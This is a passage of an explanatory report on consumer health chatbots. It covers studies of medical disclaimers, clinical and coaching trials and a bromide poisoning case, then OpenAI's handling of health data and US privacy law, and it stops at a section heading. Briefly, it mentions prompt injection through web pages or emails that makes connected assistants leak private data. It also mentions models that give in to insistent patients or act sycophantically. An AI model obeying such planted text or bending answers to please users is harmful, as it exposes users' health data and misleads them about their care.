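If people accept a quarter of wrong answers about chest pain, an obvious remedy is to warn them, but chatbots now include warnings in their answers less often. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They looked for explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice.

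| Year the model came out | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, where an error can poison someone. The use of disclaimers also varied between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, added them to 57.2% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never did.

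Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer that said "go to an emergency department now" would be recorded as having none, although it is more useful than a reminder that the model is not a doctor. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any notice on the chatbot's own page. The study reports a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the study's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from 2025, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

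The loss of these disclaimers matters only if they helped people. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey could not isolate the effect of disclaimers, because their wording varied between scenarios and the answers with disclaimers also differed from the others in accuracy and tone.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) was better designed for that. The experiment randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual small line stating that AI can make mistakes. The other four worked through a series of cards, each with a risk, an example from a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health. Two of these four groups also learned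 why the risks arise, for example that a model generates likely text and often can't trace its sources. Everyone then saw the same five conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about trust.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards, a noticeable but not large difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining the causes made no clear difference.

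Knowing the risks did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had also hoped it would. Average confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The cards seemed to raise confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower it among those who dislike analytical thinking. But these were two of 15 such comparisons, and the test of AI knowledge had only two questions, so these findings need repeating.

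Lower trust is an improvement only if people lose trust mainly in the wrong answers. A person who distrusts everything a chatbot tells her will also ignore its advice to ring for an ambulance. Zhou and colleagues did not test which answers people stopped trusting, or measure what they did afterwards. They cite earlier experiments in which keeping disclaimers on screen or highlighting uncertain phrases reduced overreliance on AI, though the effects varied between tasks and users. Much of that research uses tasks with answers that researchers can easily check. These studies show that a detailed warning can change attitudes, but none shows that it leads people to make better decisions about their health.

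### Two trials around the clinic in China

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that prepare people for care instead of replacing it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a family doctor. PreA asks about symptoms, suggests possible diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist.

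The researchers randomly assigned patients, or relatives who came with them, to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see a specialist without using it first. They analysed the results of 2,069 people, who saw 111 specialists. People who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help.

| Average result | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
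| Patients' rating of how easy communication was (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients' rating of the doctor's attentiveness (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Doctors' rating of how well the report helped coordinate care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients found their doctors more attentive even though consultations were shorter, presumably because less of the time went on basic questions. But the patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The doctors' ratings are easier to explain, because without PreA the report they received gave only the patient's age and sex, and almost any summary would have been an improvement.

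Doctors in the trial also saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, though that comparison was not randomised. Patients' visits took longer overall, because they spent about three and a half minutes with PreA and their consultations were only slightly more than one minute shorter.

None of these outcomes measures patients' health. Tao and colleagues compared the doctors' notes between groups and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as a sign that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, which is reassuring. But there is also no sign that patients got better treatment, only that they got similar treatment more quickly and liked it more.

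The second trial, by an overlapping team, took place outside hospitals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, recruited people in towns and villages across 11 Chinese provinces and analysed results from 2,113 of them. All consulted a chatbot called P&P Care, but half first watched videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start the conversation and when to end it. The trial therefore tested the videos and can't show whether the chatbot was better than ordinary care.

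The main outcome was how well a person's side of the conversation showed awareness of their own health needs. Assessors who did not know who had watched the videos gave an average score of 2.95 to people who had and 2.34 to people who had not. Even the higher score was below the 3.5 out of 5 that the designers had aimed for during development. People who had watched the videos also had longer conversations. A few minutes of practical instruction therefore changed people's behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that a risk warning does the same.

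Older people gained about twice as much from the videos as those under 40. Li and colleagues also report that all the chatbot's replies were safe and free of invented facts. Given the error rates in other studies, that would be very unusual for a small, older-generation OpenAI model, which raises doubts about how strict the checks were.

### Coaching and understanding

Coaching trials come closer to measuring health, because weight and blood sugar are easy to record. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review from October 2026, identifies a randomised trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues as the strongest. It compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. The target was to lose at least 4% of body weight and get at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week. In the AI group, 23 of 183 people (12.6%) achieved both, compared with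 23 of 185 (12.4%) in the human-coached group.

More people started the AI programme than the human-coached one (93% against 83%) and more completed it (64% against 50%), but they did not end up healthier. In the human-coached group, 20.0% lost 5% of their body weight, against 16.9% in the AI group. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI as no worse if it was less than 15 percentage points behind, a generous margin when only a fifth of people succeed. Still, a programme that does about as well without a human coach could reach many more people. The comparison doesn't show how either programme would do against no programme.

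The same review describes a study in which messages personalised by AI did no better than fixed messages. The difference in body mass index was zero, and people were no more likely to exercise for half an hour a day.

Studies without a comparison group report much better results. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes 81 people who used a virtual coach called Paola for 12 weeks. They exercised almost 110 minutes more per week and lost an average of 1.3 kg. But people who sign up for such a study are often ready to change anyway, and the review finds larger controlled studies less encouraging. Paola also ran on IBM's Watson and, like many products sold as AI coaching, was not based on a large language model, so the results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, finds mixed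 evidence, with more positive results for short-term changes in behaviour.

The woman with the cholesterol result is most likely to benefit by understanding the number and arriving at the clinic with better questions. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks about how they used language models. The patients used them to understand medical terms, prepare for appointments and discuss decisions with their doctors, and also for comfort. The study can show what people find useful, but not whether they did better than patients without a chatbot.

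*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review published in July 2026, concludes that these tools tend to make communication clearer and help patients understand, if the information is accurate. Patients often liked the extra detail in the models' answers. Knowing what is happening to their bodies benefits patients even if their health doesn't improve. But patients can feel they have understood a result when they haven't, and their ratings of an answer measure only the feeling.

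### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In the best-known case of harm, a 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his doctors' report, records that he had no psychiatric history and at first denied taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test showed a very high chloride level, but his other results were not consistent with this. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him.

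Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. By then his doctors, with advice from a poison control centre, suspected bromide. Bromide is chemically so similar to chloride that the laboratory's test can register one as the other. It was common in sedatives until American regulators removed it because it builds up in the body and disturbs the nerves. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

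Once he had recovered with fluids and an antipsychotic drug, he told his doctors that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. For three months he had seasoned his food with sodium bromide bought online. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He left hospital after three weeks and was still well two weeks later.

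Nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. His doctors never saw the conversation, and inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4. They don't know how he worded the question, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning in the answer. They think the answer probably referred to other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That is a serious weakness, since a doctor would surely have asked. But their question, as they report it, didn't mention diet.

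Live Science's account of the case became more definite over time. In 2025, its *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* stated that the chatbot's exact answer was unknown. A year later, its *Diagnostic dilemma* made two claims that the doctors' report does not support: that the chatbot had suggested swapping sodium chloride for sodium bromide, and that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet.

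*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, October 2026) describes a test that put the man's question and five common health questions to four current chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good and that the remaining problem was what they left out, which fits the larger studies of accuracy. The test was small and informal, and it can't have used the man's own words because the original conversation is missing, but it suggests that this particular error has become unlikely.

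### Why nobody has a rate of harm or benefit

A case report can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it came about. This one gives doctors a good reason to ask confused patients what they have been eating and where they got the idea. It can't show how often such harm happens, or whether the man would have found bromide without a chatbot. He already had his theory and was determined to act on it, and he could have learned about bromide from a chemistry website.

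In April 2026, the Canadian Medical Association surveyed 645 physicians, according to CP24 (2026). McGill University's *Expert* (2026) reports that 97% had intervened after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet, including advice from AI. That figure covers social media and ordinary websites as well as chatbots, and it includes any doctor who has seen even one such case among thousands of patients.

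Global News reports that in an earlier survey of the public by the same association, people who had followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to report a negative effect on their health as a result. This is worrying but hard to interpret, because seriously ill people have more reason to ask for advice and more chances to get worse, and respondents had to judge for themselves what had caused the problem.

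Some harm from chatbot advice, such as distress, never leads to hospital care. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analysed 337 discussions involving AI on a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their families. In roughly one in six, the person who brought up AI felt overwhelmed by what it had told them. One frightened patient posted test results after a chatbot had interpreted them alarmingly. Other members reviewed the results and offered reassurance, but only one briefly suggested that the chatbot might have misread them. Members usually helped the person without discussing the AI's answer, so a mistake in it could go uncorrected. The one-in-six figure can't be applied to users in general, because people reassured by a chatbot have less reason to post.

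To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to count both the people who acted on advice and the people harmed by it. Companies can count health conversations but rarely learn what happened next, while hospitals see the harm but often don't know that a chatbot was involved. In the bromide case, the hospital didn't know until the man had recovered enough to explain. If one in a million of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week were seriously harmed, there would be about 300 cases a week, few of which would appear in a medical journal.

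Benefits are even harder to count. If a chatbot persuades a man with a heart attack to call an ambulance, he looks to the hospital like any other patient who called in time. Researchers would also have to know what he would have done without the chatbot. A large randomised trial that followed people's health for months could answer much of this, but it would need a huge number of participants to detect serious harm, which is probably rare.

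### When the alternative is no care

Without a chatbot, many people would still not see a doctor. Some users in KFF's winter poll had turned to AI largely because they couldn't afford a doctor. Others lack time. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and can't always see a doctor about something that seems minor. In some regions, doctors are much scarcer. Li and colleagues cite an average of 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Eastern Africa, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe.

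On this view, comparing chatbots with doctors is unfair. A chatbot that is clearly worse than a doctor can still do a lot of good if it replaces guesswork, a relative's opinion or frightening search results. It costs little or nothing, is available at night, and lets people ask the same question repeatedly. Withholding it until it matches a doctor would protect people who already have a doctor but leave those without one worse off. It may also reach people who avoid medical care. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Earlier research links such scepticism to being uninsured and to putting off visits to the doctor.

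The main reply is that people with the least access to care may be the least able to spot a bad answer and may have nobody to correct it. Zhou and colleagues found that, among participants who saw only the usual disclaimer, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more. The videos in the Chinese trial helped people in rural areas less than people in cities, although rural areas have fewer doctors. Even a good answer may end with advice to see a doctor within two days, which is little help to someone who can't afford it. A sceptic who prefers the chatbot may also use it as a reason to avoid care she needs.

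This reply shows that the risks are uneven, but it does not show that people without a doctor would be better off without a chatbot. They can just as easily misread a website or trust a neighbour's bad advice. In the European survey, self-rated health knowledge made no clear difference to trust, so the gap in vulnerability may be smaller than it seems, at least among people who answer online surveys.

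The access argument is strongest when people would otherwise get no advice. It is weaker when they could search the web instead, since chatbot users in the Oxford trial did no better than people who mostly searched the web. It is weaker still where there is a free nurse helpline or a pharmacist nearby. A trial comparing a current chatbot with no chatbot among people who have no regular doctor would test the argument directly. Li and colleagues could not include a usual-care group, partly because the areas they studied had so few doctors.

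## Where health data go after the conversation

After the woman with the cholesterol result closes the app, OpenAI still has the conversation. The rules for her blood test depend on how it reached ChatGPT. If she photographed the laboratory report and uploaded it to an ordinary chat, the same rules apply as for any other uploaded photo. If ChatGPT fetched the result from her clinic, a separate notice for connected health data also applies. The two cases are easy to confuse, and OpenAI loosened the rules for connected data three times in 2026.

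### One blood test inside OpenAI

OpenAI stores chats and files on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. It encrypts them and adds further encryption for connected health data. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the connection, but not from OpenAI, which has to decrypt them before a model can process them.

OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors look at chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, deal with faults and support requests, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out only of having their chats used to improve models. The company also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, although it invites them to connect their medical records.

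*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to help improve its models by reading and rating real conversations, sometimes from start to finish. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the chats doubted that users knew about this. The work also benefits users, since part of its purpose is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

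OpenAI trains new models on people's ChatGPT conversations, including uploaded images and files, unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers new conversations, so it offers little protection for a report uploaded a month earlier. If a user later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation despite the opt-out.

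A future model is unlikely to reproduce a user's LDL cholesterol result for a stranger, because OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data and one number among billions of sentences has little effect on the model. The bigger risk is probably that training creates more copies of the chat and lets more people read it. Deleting the chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

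The chatbot can also save a memory from her conversation, for example that she is worried about her cholesterol, and that memory will remain after her connection to the clinic ends.

### Advertising and other apps

ChatGPT now shows ads to some users. Which ads they see can depend on factors including the current topic, past chats and memory, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not give advertisers the conversations, and it does not allow ads near personal health topics. Its *Ad policies* describe these as conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Software has to apply that description to millions of chats, and it isn't obvious whether a question about slightly raised LDL cholesterol counts as sensitive.

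Health businesses are starting to advertise in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to allow some health ads by August 2026, after changing its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In November, WebMD Ignite started to offer ChatGPT advertising to American hospital groups in collaboration with OpenAI (Pennic, 2026, *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*). A hospital that buys an ad doesn't see anybody's chats, but the arrangement gives OpenAI a financial reason to narrow its definition of a sensitive conversation.

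Data can also leave through apps the user connects. In the January version of the health feature, a user could plan meals with ChatGPT and order the groceries through Instacart. Once enabled, such an app could receive whatever parts of the conversation it needed for the request, along with the user's device type and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*. A low-sugar shopping list can suggest that the user has diabetes, and the grocery company then holds that list under its own privacy policy.

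In the current version, OpenAI checks that any sharing of health information with another app matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask them to confirm. Users can choose among four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI labels the last of these an elevated risk.

### Deleting it

If she disconnects her clinic, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated from the record in a conversation stays in her chat history until she deletes that conversation, and OpenAI may then take up to another 30 days to remove it. She also has to delete any memories. Removing one LDL result may therefore require her to disconnect the clinic, delete every chat that mentions it, and check her list of memories.

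Even then, OpenAI may keep a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, or that it must keep for security or legal reasons. Users can request a copy of what is left, or its deletion, through the company's privacy portal.

### From a separate space to every conversation

The table shows how the rules for connected data changed. OpenAI described the January rules when it launched ChatGPT Health. The last column combines a permission change from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September with its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November.

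| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Only in a separate health space | Any conversation | Any conversation |
| Permission, by default | Once, when connecting | Before each use | No request before ordinary uses, for connections made since 14 September |
| Training on the synced data | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use the data | No | No | Possible, unless the user opts out |
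| Memories from health chats | Stay in the health space | Can appear elsewhere | Can appear elsewhere |

Under the January separation, ChatGPT could bring facts from ordinary chats into the health space, such as a recent house move, but health information could not flow back. OpenAI removed the separation because early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the health space. This is good evidence that the separate space was inconvenient. It is weaker evidence that people wanted their records available in every chat, because some may have stayed outside to ask a question without their records.

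In September, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use connected data without asking each time, and it made that the default for new connections. This is a different measure from the earlier "more than 70%" figure. New users who prefer to be asked, as the remaining users did, now have to find the setting themselves, although ChatGPT still applies extra checks before sensitive actions such as emailing their data to someone.

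The move leaves health data less separate from other chats. In January, users who wanted to remove their health data knew where to find them. Now a recipe chat may mention a user's diabetes, and a chat about a hiking trip may mention her knee operation, so she has more places to search, and someone looking over her shoulder is more likely to read something private. ChatGPT may also send her updates unprompted when new records arrive. People who used the January version still have their old chats in a project with its own memory, and others can set up a similar project if they know the option exists.

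The change to training is the most serious of the three. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on chats that used connected data, whatever the user's general settings. This promise still appeared in a version of the help page from after mid-September. The November notice limits the promise to the synced data and lets OpenAI use conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from them, depending on the user's settings. The stated purpose is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant.

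Suppose ChatGPT fetches both LDL values from the clinic and writes, "Your LDL rose from 85 to 130 while you were on a statin." OpenAI won't train on the values as they arrived from the clinic, but it may train on that sentence, which includes both values and her medicine. Excluding synced data from training thus protects people less than it appears to if they discuss their records in any detail.

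The promise about advertising narrowed in the same way. In July it covered connected data and the conversations that used them, but in November it covered only the synced data. Nothing indicates that OpenAI has begun to use those conversations to target ads, and its rule against ads near personal health topics still applies.

Someone who connected her records in July because of the earlier promise, and never checked her general training setting, may now be contributing her health chats to model training. The notice has no separate rule for chats from before the change. OpenAI commits to posting new versions on its website, but it does not have to email users about important changes. Users can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls.

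### What rivals promise

When Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March 2026, it promised not to train models on health conversations and to keep them separate from ordinary Copilot chats. OpenAI has removed a similar separation. Anthropic promised in January that it would not train Claude on connected health data or store them in Claude's memory. For ordinary Claude chats, consumer terms from 2025 let users decide whether Anthropic may train on them. If users agree, the company may keep new chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they refuse. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

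On paper, both sets of launch promises are stricter than OpenAI's current rules, but they are only about as strict as the promises OpenAI made in January, which lasted ten months. Google made a firmer promise when it bought Fitbit, one it can't drop by editing a web page. To get the European Commission's approval in 2020, it agreed not to use European users' Fitbit health data for its advertising for ten years.

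### Leaks, courts and buyers

A company can change its policy so that data lose their protection, without breaking any rule. Data can also leak without the company intending it.

Software faults can expose chatbot conversations. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI also found that the bug could have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Even a short title, such as "Rising LDL on statin", would reveal quite a lot to a stranger. The incident predates connected records by almost three years, so it gives little idea of what a serious breach would expose now.

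Health records are at risk even if they are never shared with a chatbot. In 2024, hackers broke into the American payments company Change Healthcare and obtained data about roughly 190 million people, most of whom had probably never heard of the company. Sharing records with a chatbot company adds to the risk that already exists at clinics, insurers and the firms that work for them.

Users sometimes publish their own chats by accident. In the summer of 2025, some shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches. The users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, and many had evidently not understood what it did. OpenAI removed the option within days of the first news reports. In the January health space, people could still create a link to a health conversation. This makes it easy to send an explanation to a relative, but it leaves a copy that anyone with the link can open.

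Courts can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted. Until late September, if a consumer deleted a conversation about a miscarriage, OpenAI still had to store it. Later that year, the judge ordered the company to give the publishers' side 20 million de-identified chats, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted evidence about news articles, but a sample that large must contain many health questions.

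When an assistant is connected to other apps, an attacker can use text on a web page or in an email to make it disclose private data it can access. OpenAI tests its health safeguards by having people try to defeat them, which should find some weaknesses before attackers do.

### When the company is for sale

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' conversations up for auction. Users often continue these conversations for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. People confide in the characters, even though Character.AI isn't a health product. In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Maryland's attorney general referred to children's "innermost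 thoughts and deepest fears".

The data up for auction included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell the data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm created one day before Character.AI picked it. The attorneys general wanted the court to change the terms of the auction, not ban any sale, and told the judge that privacy and the protection of minors had to come first.

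The auction was set for 1 December, according to Constantin. Adults had relied on the same promise as the minors, so the bankruptcy put their conversations at risk as well.

OpenAI is in a very different financial position, but its policy contains a similar provision. The November notice includes the sentence "We do not sell Personal Data of our users", but it also allows OpenAI to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction. Companies usually include such a clause so that a merger or takeover can go ahead. A person who trusts OpenAI with her record is therefore also trusting any future owner. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told The Record that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". Some laws limit what a company can do, but her point about promises applies to Character.AI's users.

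### Health facts in ordinary chats

All these rules depend on recognising health data, but much of what people reveal to a chatbot about their health doesn't look medical. Over a month, a woman might ask for dinner ideas without soft cheese, a polite excuse for skipping a wine tasting, and how much notice companies like hers require for leave. None of these is a health question, but together they suggest that she is pregnant, perhaps before she has told her family.

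People have always been able to infer personal facts from what others write, but a language model can do it cheaply for millions of accounts. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich led by Robin Staab gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments and asked it to guess traits such as age, location and income. Its first guess was correct in up to 85% of cases. The researchers did not test guesses about illnesses, which may be harder. OpenAI already predicts on a large scale which users are under 18, and withholds ads from their accounts.

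A wrong guess can also do harm. If a chatbot stores the woman's supposed pregnancy as a memory, that memory may affect the medical advice she gets for months. If she avoids cheese and wine only because she dislikes them, she has no reason to look for the error. Disconnecting her medical records would not remove the guess, because it did not come from them.

Companies often respond to such worries by de-identifying data, which means removing names and other details that point to a person. This helps against casual readers, since a contractor who sees a cholesterol question without a username can't easily find out who asked it.

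Removing names from chats gives less protection against someone who has other information to compare them with. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A later calculation put the share nearer 63%. A chat may contain far more than three facts. Many 58-year-old women have diabetes and high cholesterol, but if one adds that she teaches music in a small town and had her blood taken on the day of her son's wedding, her neighbours would recognise her.

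A set of exact test results can identify a person even without a name attached. Many people have an LDL of 130, but hardly any two have the same twenty results from the same morning. A clinic, laboratory or insurer that holds the original results could therefore match them to a nameless copy. Rounding the numbers would make this harder, but it could also make the chatbot's answer less reliable, since a small change in a potassium result sometimes matters.

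Free text is the hardest data to de-identify. Software can delete a column labelled "name", but in a sentence it has to recognise names, nicknames, employers and unusual events. The name of the man who poisoned himself with bromide isn't in his doctors' report, yet anyone who knew him would recognise the story. De-identification lowers the risk to users but doesn't remove it, so OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats matters to people who believe they have deleted everything.

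### What users can do

Sharing less is the most reliable protection, because a company can't leak, sell or hand over what it never received. It often makes little difference to the advice, since a short summary served patients about as well as their full notes in Google's study. If the woman with the cholesterol result uploads her laboratory report, she can crop out the top of the page, where her name, date of birth and patient number usually appear. That hides her identity from a contractor who reads the chat, but OpenAI still knows whose account the chat came from.

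Temporary chats stay out of the history and create no memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on them. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and a court could require it to keep the copy for longer. Since August, users have been able to let a temporary chat draw on existing memories and connected apps. This option was off by default when OpenAI introduced it, but the company's more recent guidance mentions turning personalisation off at the start, so the setting is worth checking. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, subject to the regular rules.

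Temporary chats work better for a single embarrassing question than for managing a long illness. Someone adjusting her insulin needs the chatbot to know last week's doses, which she would have to retype in each temporary chat. She may do better with a project that has its own memory, with training turned off. This restores much of the January separation, although OpenAI would still store the conversations.

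OpenAI's locked chats feature, introduced in October, hides chats from the ordinary history and search until the user enters a code. This can matter a great deal to someone who shares a tablet with a controlling partner, but locking a chat does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company trains on it.

Running the model on her own device would keep the conversation from the company. The small sleep-advice model described earlier could fit on a phone, and a powerful home computer can run larger free models such as Gemma-3-27B, but that model gave in to insistent patients far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. A weaker model may be good enough for a question about bedtime, but a better answer about chest pain or a drug interaction is probably worth the loss of privacy.

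The phone could also calculate a month's average blood pressure from a user's watch readings and send only that figure to a large model to explain. The company running the model would then learn the average, but not what time the user got up each morning or which nights they didn't wear the watch. This works well for measurements, which software can condense by a fixed rule. It works less well for a doctor's notes, because a small model on the phone would have to select the relevant sentences and could leave out the one that would have changed the advice.

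## Which privacy laws protect data given to a chatbot

The woman's clinic has a laboratory report showing her LDL result of 130, and HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, limits what the clinic may do with it. If she sends a copy to ChatGPT, HIPAA still applies to the clinic's copy but not to ChatGPT's. Most people would probably expect both copies to have the same protection.

HIPAA usually doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot, because it binds only certain organisations and does not cover health information as such. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, the law applies to health care providers, insurers and clearing houses, which convert medical bills into a standard format. These are the covered entities, and the law also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle patient data for them. A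 company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually neither. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article by the legal scholar Gary Liu, gives the similar example that HIPAA covers a pharmacy's list of a customer's prescriptions, but not the same list in the app where she looked for a discount coupon.

If a patient asks her clinic to send her record to an app, the clinic generally has to do so. Under HHS guidance, a provider can't refuse on the grounds that the app will share the data for research or doesn't encrypt stored data. The provider also isn't liable under HIPAA if the app later has a breach. This stops clinics from using privacy as an excuse to withhold records from patients, but it leaves patients to judge the app's security.

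### When the hospital supplies the chatbot

HIPAA can apply to a chatbot that a hospital supplies, even if it uses the same language model as a chatbot open to the public. HHS (2016) gives the example of a company that runs a patient portal for a provider, which makes the company a business associate. If the portal includes a chatbot, the company behind it handles patients' data on the hospital's behalf, so HIPAA binds that company too. It must sign a contract with the hospital about how it will use and protect the data, and both can face penalties if it misuses the data.

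HIPAA can apply to a developer for one product but not another. A company that makes record software for hospitals is their business associate under HIPAA. If it also sells a health app to the public as a separate line of business, HHS does not treat it as a business associate when patients send their records to that app.

Amazon's Health AI is a harder case because Amazon also owns the One Medical clinics. Someone who uses the assistant as a One Medical patient is using a health care provider, while a shopper who asks it about vitamins may not be. The shopper probably can't tell from the conversation which rules apply, so she would have to read the privacy notice or ask.

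Jordan Dale, who leads health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, says few people read such notices. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Dale is glad patients use these tools but warns that HIPAA does not cover consumer products such as ChatGPT Health. He hopes health systems will eventually offer their own, mainly so that patients can go straight from the chatbot to treatment. This could also bring more conversations under HIPAA.

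For now, federal policy is making it easier for records to leave HIPAA's protection. In November 2026, HHS issued a rule that gives providers 15 days, half the previous limit, to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule also provides for free transfers to "personal health applications", which it defines as consumer apps that no covered entity or business associate manages (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and most organisations then have 180 days to comply.

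Patients have good reasons to want access to their records through health apps. Kristen Valdes, the head of b.well, has used more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Valdes has a commercial interest, since b.well fetched the records for ChatGPT Health. The new HIPAA rule, however, puts no new duties on the apps that receive the data.

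### Broken promises and the FTC

The main federal protection outside HIPAA comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. For example, a company deceives its users if it promises not to share their health data with advertisers and then shares it.

In 2023, the FTC accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of giving Facebook, Snapchat and others its users' email addresses and information from a questionnaire about their mental health. BetterHelp had told users that their information would stay private. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

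This protection depends heavily on what a company has promised. If a chatbot company openly states that it trains on health conversations, it is hard to accuse the company of deception for doing so. Unfairness is a broader test, but the FTC has to show substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers.

Changing a privacy policy also doesn't always release a company from its earlier promises. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected under a stricter one. The FTC could make the same argument against a chatbot company that loosened its rules on training and applied the change to old conversations without asking users. But only the FTC can bring such a case under this law, and it has to choose among many companies.

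### The Health Breach Notification Rule

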